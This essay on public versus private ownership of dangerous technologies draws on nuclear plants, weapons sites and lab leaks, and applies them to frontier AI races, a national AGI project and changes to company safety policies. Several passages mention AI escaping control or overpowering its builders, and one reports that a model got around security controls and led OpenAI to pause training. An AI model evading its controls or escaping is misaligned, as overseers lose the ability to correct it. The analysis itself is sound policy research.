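Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a company to do it. The choice matters mainly because contracts can't describe everything the government wants. If they could, the government could hold a company and a public employee to the same terms. A prison contract can specify the number of meals and the hours of guard training, but not how much force a guard should use in every fight. Whoever controls the prison makes the decisions that the contract doesn't cover.

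A company that finds a cheaper way of working keeps the savings, and it doesn't pay for any resulting damage that its contract doesn't cover. A public manager needs the government's permission to make the same change, and the government considers the damage when deciding. But the manager has little reason to look for improvements, since the government takes much of the gain and could have someone else carry out the idea.

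The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each of the three ideas takes the manager effort worth 3 to develop. A company must bargain with the government to be paid for better quality, and the two split the gain equally. The public manager, who is partly replaceable, gets a quarter of any net gain.

| Idea | Value to society, after effort | Company | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 10, does 15 of damage that the contract doesn't cover | −8 | Gains 7, goes ahead | Government would refuse |
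| Saves 10, does 2 of damage | 5 | Gains 7, goes ahead | Would lose 1, doesn't bother |
| Improves quality by 10, after costs | 7 | Gains 2, goes ahead | Would lose 0.5, doesn't bother |

The company carries out all three ideas and leaves society 4 better off. The public manager does nothing, so society is no better or worse off. If the damage in the top row were 20 instead of 15, the company would do more harm than good overall. The choice of owner therefore depends heavily on the size of the worst damage that a contract doesn't cover.

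In the general model, effort *e* spent on cutting costs saves *c(e)* and does damage *b(e)*, and each unit of effort costs 1. The best level for society is where *c′(e)* − *b′(e)* = 1, so that the last unit's saving just covers its cost and the damage it does. The company ignores the damage and goes too far, stopping only when *c′(e)* = 1. The public manager stops where (λ/2)(*c′(e)* − *b′(e)*) = 1, where λ is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose by replacing the manager. Because λ is never more than 1, the public manager always stops too soon. The main model assumes that damage never exceeds the saving, which rules out the top row of the table, but Hart and colleagues say that cases where it does are easy to analyse.

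They had little evidence on quality. A state evaluation in Tennessee counted 214 injuries over fifteen months at a private prison, against 21 and 51 at two public ones, though the prisons may have reported injuries differently. In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR won the contract for an immigration detention centre with a low bid. It hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, as the contract allowed, but broke the contract by skimping on their training. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had not enforced the contract, even though it had officials on the premises.

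Hart and colleagues favoured private companies for making weapons, because a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters so much, but they wanted armed forces to stay public. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, whereas a government that had sold its nuclear weapons to a company would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. Software that sorts satellite photographs is like a weapon because the buyer can specify and test it, while an AI that ran much of a country's defence would be more like the army.

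The model also assumes a government that cares about all the harm its staff might do. In versions without this assumption, corrupt politicians privatise too much, because they can extract larger bribes from a sale, and politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatise too little.

### When nuclear plants changed hands

The most useful test of whether profit-seeking owners neglect a catastrophic risk comes from American nuclear power. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities with regulated prices transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power on the open market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety.

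Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved. She compared the change at reactors that changed hands with the change over the same years at reactors that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new federal rule, as long as the groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Their safety records before the sales did not differ significantly. The 2013 version of the study, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, covers 103 reactors:

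| Measure | Change after transfer | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |
| Total radiation dose to workers | −25% | Larger fall, imprecisely measured |

The estimates in the middle column are imprecise, and some could be due to chance. The figures for shutdowns and enforcement in the last column are firmer. They account for the transferred reactors running more of the time, which gave more opportunity for something to go wrong.

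Running a reactor costs about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.1 cents for a plant that burns fossil fuel to make steam, so every day out of service loses a lot of profit. The old utilities could often charge their customers for replacement power. The new owners could not, so they had more reason to prevent breakdowns, and much of the work that prevents breakdowns also prevents accidents. Entergy, one of the largest buyers, flew a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another on the company jet to repair a generator.

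Hausman's study shows the effect of exposing owners to the market while one strong federal regulator watched both groups. It does not compare state and private ownership, because the sellers were mostly private utilities too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed inspectors at plants, published their findings and could shut down any reactor. Hausman could not observe the risk of a meltdown directly, and noted that her measures might not capture how well plants stored used fuel and guarded against intruders. Unless the regulator notices, neglecting these tasks saves money without interrupting output.

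### Public bodies that break the law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public and private owners more directly. It examines about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and nearly 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It controls for size, past violations, state and local income, and other factors.

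Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break air rules, and about 20 per cent more likely to be high-priority violators. Public water utilities committed 14 per cent more health violations than private ones and 29 per cent more violations of the rules on testing and reporting. The absolute gaps are small. About 11 per cent of the plants and hospitals broke some air rule in a typical year, so a 9 per cent increase adds roughly one percentage point. In a wider air comparison covering all large facilities, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

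Regulators were also about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public plant or hospital for breaking air pollution rules than a private one. They were slightly less likely to use other penalties against public facilities, but those differences could be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro give plausible reasons for both results. A company can often pass the cost of cleaner equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. Fining a public body takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and a regulator can't close a town's only waterworks. Nor could the Environmental Protection Agency credibly threaten to shut down the US Navy. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a court case over a dam that violated environmental law, Congress granted it an exemption.

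The study provides little direct evidence about armed forces, since local governments owned most of the public facilities and only 15 of the power plants were federal. The mechanism should be stronger for a military AI programme, which would have more powerful political allies than a town waterworks and could cite secrecy to keep inspectors out. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions remedies besides selling public facilities, namely stronger incentives and more help for agencies that struggle to comply.

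### The nuclear weapons plants

American nuclear weapons plants had almost no outside regulation for four decades. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission both ordered the plutonium and decided whether the plants that made it were safe. Its successors, ending with the Department of Energy (DOE), kept that arrangement. Companies ran the plants under contract, but the government owned the plants, set production targets and covered most losses.

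In December 1949, operators at Hanford, the plutonium site that DuPont had built, deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plants. The release was hundreds of times larger than the iodine release from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Nobody warned people living downwind, and they learned of it only when the government made old documents public in 1986.

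The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb parts. It had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. Scientists from outside the plant then tested nearby soil and told the public about the contamination. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the site. Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged nobody at the Department of Energy, although it owned the plant and had supervised the work.

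The Department of Energy had long argued that the law on hazardous waste did not apply to its weapons plants. A federal judge rejected that argument in 1984, and in 1992 Congress made clear that states could fine federal facilities for breaking the law. At the most contaminated sites, the department must now sign clean-up agreements with state regulators and the Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). These agreements can also raise costs. Experts told GAO that at a laboratory in Idaho the department passed over a cheaper and technically sound treatment for one kind of waste because of an existing agreement.

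Cleaning up after the earlier neglect will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hanford still has about 55 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. According to GAO's *Hanford Cleanup*, the Department of Energy expects to spend between $364 billion and $589 billion there, with active work until 2086. Nationwide, GAO attributes $538.6 billion of the federal government's $667.3 billion environmental liability for 2025 to the department. The Hanford range and the national total come from different calculations, so one is not a share of the other. Neither is very reliable. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Letter* reports that outside auditors could not get enough evidence to support parts of the 2025 liability, including changes to the Hanford estimate.

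Private chemical companies also dumped waste freely in the 1940s and 1950s, and a company racing to make plutonium might have done no better. But after Congress passed strict waste laws in the 1970s, the department spent years arguing that its own plants were exempt, a defence few companies could have tried. Hart and colleagues assume that a public owner takes into account the damage that cost-cutting does. Officials at the weapons plants, however, were accountable for delivering warheads, while the damage fell on neighbours who did not know about it and on taxpayers decades later.

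### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps. A government safety engineer later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, but the public did not see his memo until 2013. Bombers also crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and at Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and the conventional explosives in their bombs detonated and scattered plutonium.

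No accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion, which might reflect good design, good luck or both. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records to try to find out which, by testing two theories. The first holds that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, install backups, train people hard and learn from mistakes. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly will eventually fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Nuclear forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, so they should have fit the first theory well.

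Sagan found far more near misses than one would expect from that theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the signal for war. Pilots were heading for the runway in fighters carrying nuclear weapons when an officer drove out to stop them.

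Backups could also create new dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule had been circling there so that, if the base's early-warning radar went silent, the crew could check whether it was still standing. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber at once, much as they would in a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that military units often blamed individuals or played down incidents, so the organisation learned less from them than it could have.

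Secrecy made such learning harder but not impossible. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety equipment, designed better locks and switches after the early crashes. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), they then spent years pressing the armed forces to modify or retire older bombs, despite objections about cost and readiness. No company has kept its own nuclear arsenal, so there is no private record to compare. Sagan's evidence does rule out the assumption that military discipline alone will prevent accidents.

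### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The laboratory's work broke a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, so the government had another reason to lie about the accident.

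Two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. The story lasted thirteen years, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the meat story plausible, then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in line with the wind on 2 April, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994.

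A civilian laboratory leak the previous year was handled more openly. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease and later died. Health officials traced and vaccinated her contacts, the government set up an inquiry, and a trade union leaked the inquiry's report within months. British democracy accounts for much of the difference, since the Soviet state hid civilian disasters too. But outsiders also knew about the Birmingham laboratory and could inspect it. Because of military secrecy, the Soviet doctors treated patients without knowing what had been released or where.

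### How the navy kept its reactors safe

The strongest evidence that a military programme can be very safe comes from the US Navy. Its ships and submarines have run nuclear reactors since the 1950s, for more than 7,000 reactor-years, and the navy reports no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Most of this record comes from the navy itself, but a large release would have been hard to hide because nuclear ships often visit foreign ports, where the hosts take their own radiation measurements.

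Other armed forces with reactors did much worse than the US Navy. An experimental US Army reactor in Idaho exploded in January 1961 and killed its three operators, after one of them pulled a control rod out too far by hand. A cooling failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed eight of the crew that year, and a refuelling accident near Vladivostok killed ten people in 1985. All of these programmes were military and largely secret, so neither military control nor secrecy can explain the US Navy's success.

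Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme for more than thirty years. He held posts in both the navy and the civilian atomic agency, so an admiral who wanted a ship at sea could not easily overrule him. His successors have the same double role and serve for eight years, much longer than most senior officers stay in a post. Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to join the programme. Crews train on working reactors on land, and examiners can stop a crew from operating its reactor until it has retrained. Headquarters keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, and expects reports of small faults before they become large ones.

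GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) also describes the programme's responsibility as "cradle-to-grave", from the design of a reactor to the disposal of its fuel. In the terms of Hart and colleagues, the office that would save money by taking a shortcut also has to deal with the damage, which was never true at Hanford. Crews have an even more direct interest in safety because they sleep near the reactor.

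Such caution is expensive. The naval programme expected dismantling its first prototype submarine reactor in Idaho to cost $870 million in 2025 prices. The Department of Energy's clean-up office did the work for about $117 million. GAO attributes the saving partly to experienced contractors and partly to less strict precautions, which suited a building due for demolition. The original estimate was deliberately high, so the true saving was probably smaller.

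Protecting the reactor did not always protect the crew. When the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the most likely cause was a burst pipe followed by an automatic reactor shutdown. The shutdown protected the reactor as designed, but the crew could not restart it quickly enough to drive the submarine to the surface. The navy then changed its restart procedure and began strict checks on hulls and pipes. The programme's culture has also had flaws. In 2014 the navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the programme for sharing exam answers at a training site in South Carolina.

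No outside regulator could overrule the naval programme. Civilian nuclear regulators reviewed its designs, but only as advisers. The weapons plants had much the same legal freedom but used it very differently. This suggests that self-regulation can work when the people in charge of safety have enough authority, but that nothing guarantees they will have it.

### Which lessons apply to AI

AI companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that their customers notice. A company whose coding assistant deletes files will lose business, much as the owner of a reactor that keeps breaking down loses money. Hausman's results give some reason to expect private owners to handle such faults well, perhaps better than a public body would. The results are much less reassuring about a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, or one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control. Those dangers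 fall mainly on people who never bought the product, and may not reduce sales until it is too late to prevent the harm.

Nuclear companies faced a regulator that could close their plants over dangers the market ignored. AI has no comparable regulator, one that licenses every developer, keeps inspectors permanently on site and has a long record of ordering shutdowns. Private AI development is therefore closer to the top row of the illustrative table than to nuclear power. Moving the work to a defence ministry would remove the profit motive, but it would also make an effective regulator harder to create, because the ministry could claim the exemptions that the weapons plants relied on.

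AI safety is also harder to measure. Hausman could count fires and shutdowns because the law required plants to report them, and Konisky and Teodoro could count violations because pollution limits were numerical. AI developers and governments have no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing a disaster. If a state took over a frontier developer, safety could get much better or much worse without any published figure showing it. Standardized incident reports, collected for a year or two before any transfer, would at least provide a baseline.

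Parts of the naval model would transfer easily to a state AI programme. A government could give a safety director a long term, a separate line of command and the power to stop work, and make the same office responsible for a system from training to retirement. Other parts depend on the technology. Rickover's engineers could calculate heat, pressure and radiation, knew what a failing reactor looked like, and used a few conservative designs for decades. AI researchers cannot yet reliably predict what a new model will do from how they trained it, and developers replace their best models within months.

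An armed force could still follow the navy's example with the AI it uses, by choosing a few well-studied models and changing them slowly. A programme racing a rival to build the world's most capable model would find this much harder, because it would keep replacing systems before their operators had learned how they fail.

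## Speed, racing and the time left for safety work

Reaching AGI first can conflict with being careful, and people who want the state to run AI development often expect it to do both. A project that finishes sooner has less time to learn how to make its systems safe, unless it gets so far ahead of its rivals that it can stop to work on safety without being overtaken.

### Would a state project be faster?

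In 1942 only a government could pay for an atomic bomb, but companies already spend more on frontier AI than the US government spent on the Manhattan or Apollo programmes. Chessen and Martell estimate that each programme cost about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today.

| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| A programme on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo | About $100 billion |
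| Capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned in early 2026 | About $650 billion |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion |

These figures measure somewhat different things. The companies' total covers data centres at home and abroad for all their services, and most of the Pentagon's request was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. But the gap is so wide that a new Apollo-sized budget would not by itself put a government ahead. If a takeover drove away private investors, the state would first have to replace their money.

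A state could gain more speed by pooling the computing power that rival companies now use separately. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown roughly four- or fivefold a year, so merging four equal developers would immediately give one project about a year's growth. This is a rough upper limit, because many of the companies' chips are busy serving customers. The gain would also come only once. The merged staff could share discoveries that they now keep from each other. A government could also speed up permits for power stations, but it can do that without taking over the companies.

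Budget and security rules would slow a state project down. The Pentagon usually starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money, which is longer than a frontier model stays competitive. A top-secret clearance can take more than six months, and the United States generally gives clearances only to citizens. In 2022 about as many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China as in the United States, so a classified project would lose many of them or have to make exceptions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that cutting computers off from the internet and watching staff closely could deter the best people.

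A single project would also try fewer ideas. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the reasons centralising could slow the United States down. Emil Michael's complaint that the Pentagon's leading AI supplier changes every month supports this. If the lead changes that often, each company must be finding improvements the others have missed, and a single management might have rejected some of them.

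The net effect on speed depends on the arrangement. A military programme that started from nothing would almost certainly be slower than the companies. A national project that took over the companies' staff and computers might be faster for a year or so, if it avoided a long reorganisation and kept most of the researchers. Soft nationalisation would probably change the speed least, since the companies would keep their staff and investors.

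### A model of the race

Whether a faster or slower project would be safer depends partly on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to give up caution for speed. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

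Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for hostility. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. µ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, teams differ greatly in skill and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it is. If both start with complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Since winning is worth about 1 and losing is worth 0, the team's expected gain is about 0.01. Lowering safety also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss,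 so each team has a reason to lower its safety.

Both teams keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5. A win is then safe only half the time, so another cut of 0.01 would gain a team 0.005 and lose it 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, yet each team still wins half the time, so both would have been better off keeping all their precautions.

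When nobody knows any team's capability, the general result is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility *e* | Range of skill µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
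|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, and so does more hostility. But adding teams can slightly lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With hostility at 0.5 and µ at 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

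Surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can keep a safety level only as high as its lead over the next team divided by *e*, the hostility between teams. A leader ahead by 0.2 against a fully hostile rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of just 0.2. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust, and so make an agreement to stop racing harder to reach.

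These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the right values of µ or *e* for AI. The model also leaves out much of what could restrain developers. It has a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. It has no regulators who punish carelessness or customers who prefer safer products. Every precaution in the model slows a team down, although some safety research has made AI systems more useful. All teams in the model are equally hostile to each other, which poorly describes a race that includes both commercial competitors and rival states.

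### Fewer rivals at home, more hostility abroad

The model still helps to show what a national project would have to achieve. If four American companies and one Chinese developer were racing and the US government merged the four, the number of teams would fall from five to two. When no team knows its own or any other team's capability, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by their hostility, so the merger helps only if average hostility stays below two and a half times its earlier level. If µ were 1, five companies with a hostility of 0.2 would keep complete safety, while two states with a hostility of 1 would face a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

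Other forms of state involvement would not reduce the number of teams. An army that built its own frontier model while the companies continued their work would add a competitor. Nationalising one company would leave the number unchanged but might make the other companies' race with foreign developers more political.

Rivalry between companies in one country is also easier to control by other means. Forethought points out that regulation could reduce racing among Western developers without merging them, and that teams within a single project might still race each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from lowering their standards, but that this is much harder between sovereign states. A national project would therefore remove the race between domestic companies, which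 a government could already slow by law, and might intensify the race between countries, which it cannot.

How much the race would intensify depends on China. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They also note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China some of its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which a government determined to win such a race would be unlikely to do. But they think China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying a race is under way. An openly declared American national project would signal a race much more strongly than speeches do.

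### What a lead can buy

The best argument for a national project is that a country far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could use part of its lead for extra alignment work at the point when AI became dangerous. This agrees with the model, in which a leader that can see its rivals' progress takes more precautions when the gap is wide.

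Forethought argues that if pooling computing power let the United States move faster now, the country could move more slowly later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. But it adds that China might centralise too, and might do so more efficiently. China might also try harder to steal American models, or slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

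A hypothetical timetable shows how much depends on China's response. It gives the number of months from the start until each country could build a dangerously powerful AI.

| Case | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American companies | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| National project, no Chinese response | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| National project, China speeds up as much | 18 | 24 | 6 |
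| National project loses time in reorganisation, China speeds up | 27 | 24 | None |

If the United States uses its whole lead for caution, it finishes just before China does, so China's speed, not America's, determines the total time for safety work. That total is 30 months in the first two rows of the table, but a national project would give researchers 12 of those months, instead of six, to study a nearly finished system. The extra six months could help a lot, because some dangers may be impossible to investigate in weaker models. But if China speeds up as much as the United States does, the lead stays at six months and the total drops to 24.

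A lead helps safety only if the people in charge use the extra time for safety work. Forethought expects that pausing would be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even if it had a larger lead. The Manhattan Project is a worrying though inexact precedent, because its leaders continued after the race with Germany was over. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the current US administration would use a lead for safety, because it has promised global dominance in AI and shown little concern for alignment.

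The leader would also need to know how large its lead was. Barnett and Scher list this among the unsolved problems of a national project, along with recognising when the project's strategy has become too dangerous. A country that overestimated its lead could have less time than it planned for, while one that underestimated it could rush unnecessarily.

Forethought thinks centralising would probably be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the whole question very uncertain. It is also unsure how centralising would affect racing between the United States and China, though its best guess is that racing would intensify.

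### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence depends on two beliefs, and that anyone who holds both should expect a race to be disastrous. The first belief is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman don't try to show that either belief is true.

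If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles aimed at data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but enormous data centres and their demand for electricity would be difficult to conceal. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, which would make attacking less attractive but would also mean that the race was close.

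The last possibility directly challenges the argument for a large lead. A lead large enough to allow a long pause may also provoke China to attack, while one small enough not to alarm China may leave too little time for safety work. Spying doesn't remove this problem, because the American lead shrinks if China can steal the work, and China has more reason to use force if it can't.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, the danger of losing control of it would also be greater. Other countries could keep up if AI improved gradually, so only a very sudden improvement would leave them helpless. Sudden improvement would also give researchers the least time to adapt their safety methods, and an AI able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat the country that built it.

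A government might race even if it thinks it could lose control of the AI it builds. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese victory at least as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead, although this puts everyone else at risk too.

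Their way out is to change what each side expects of the other. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| Choices | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
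| Only the United States races | 2 | 0 |
| Only China races | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This low threshold depends on how bad a race is assumed to be. If holding back together were worth only 3 to each country, each would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back. Inspections could provide that confidence. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about them because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. That seems doubtful now that companies train frontier models in the same kinds of data centres that serve their customers.

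Supporters of a national project can escape the trap by giving up one of the two beliefs. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that China would attack: governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to start a war with a nuclear power. If China didn't attack, the United States could build a large lead relatively safely. Chessen and Martell reject the other belief. They expect AGI to be more like a general-purpose technology than a wonder weapon, with the benefits going to the countries that use it most widely. That would make the race less dangerous, but it would also weaken the case for a crash programme to win it.

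### How competition has changed company promises

Keeping development private doesn't avoid race dynamics. The clearest evidence is a promise Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in 2026. The first version of its safety policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

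Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

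The new policy promises a delay in narrower circumstances. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match them and to delay if necessary. Neither promise applies in a close race with a competitor that lacks strong safeguards, though the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

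This is the argument for a national lead applied to a company, and it has the same weakness. Several companies with equally good intentions could each decide that they were not far enough ahead to stop. Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its caution depend on other developers. When it revised its safety policy in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

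Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, and that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. It added that a company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND Corporation finding that protecting models against the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies. A government could provide that help without taking over the company.

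The change still matters, because the old promise was meant to hold even when it became hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. According to Anthropic's policy, the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while careless rivals move ahead, had not yet arisen. The company therefore weakened its promise in anticipation of competitive pressure, before the promise had been tested.

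Competition has sometimes raised standards too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and California and New York later required large developers to publish such frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons, as its policy then required. It says the policy had pushed it to develop these safeguards, and that their cost was reasonable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls competition that raises standards a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies usually then take more interest in it.

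Amodei admits that commercial competition also drives standards down, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without leading.

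### When companies have slowed down

Companies have nevertheless delayed work on their most powerful models. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after a model got around its security controls. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. Its CEO, Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said that no security incident had prompted it (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models.

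Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" and that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work. A delay of that length matters commercially when competitors release new models every few months, but it is a short time to solve a research problem that has been open for years. The value of the delay therefore depends on whether those staff have specific faults to fix.

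Anthropic's shares rose on news of the decision, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders might react differently to a year's delay, but the rise does count against the claim that the stock market makes any voluntary slowdown impossible.

These delays show that a private developer can slow down without an order from the state, but not that it will do so when a competitor is about to overtake it, which is when the pressure is greatest. No equivalent record exists for a state frontier project, because no government is known to run one.

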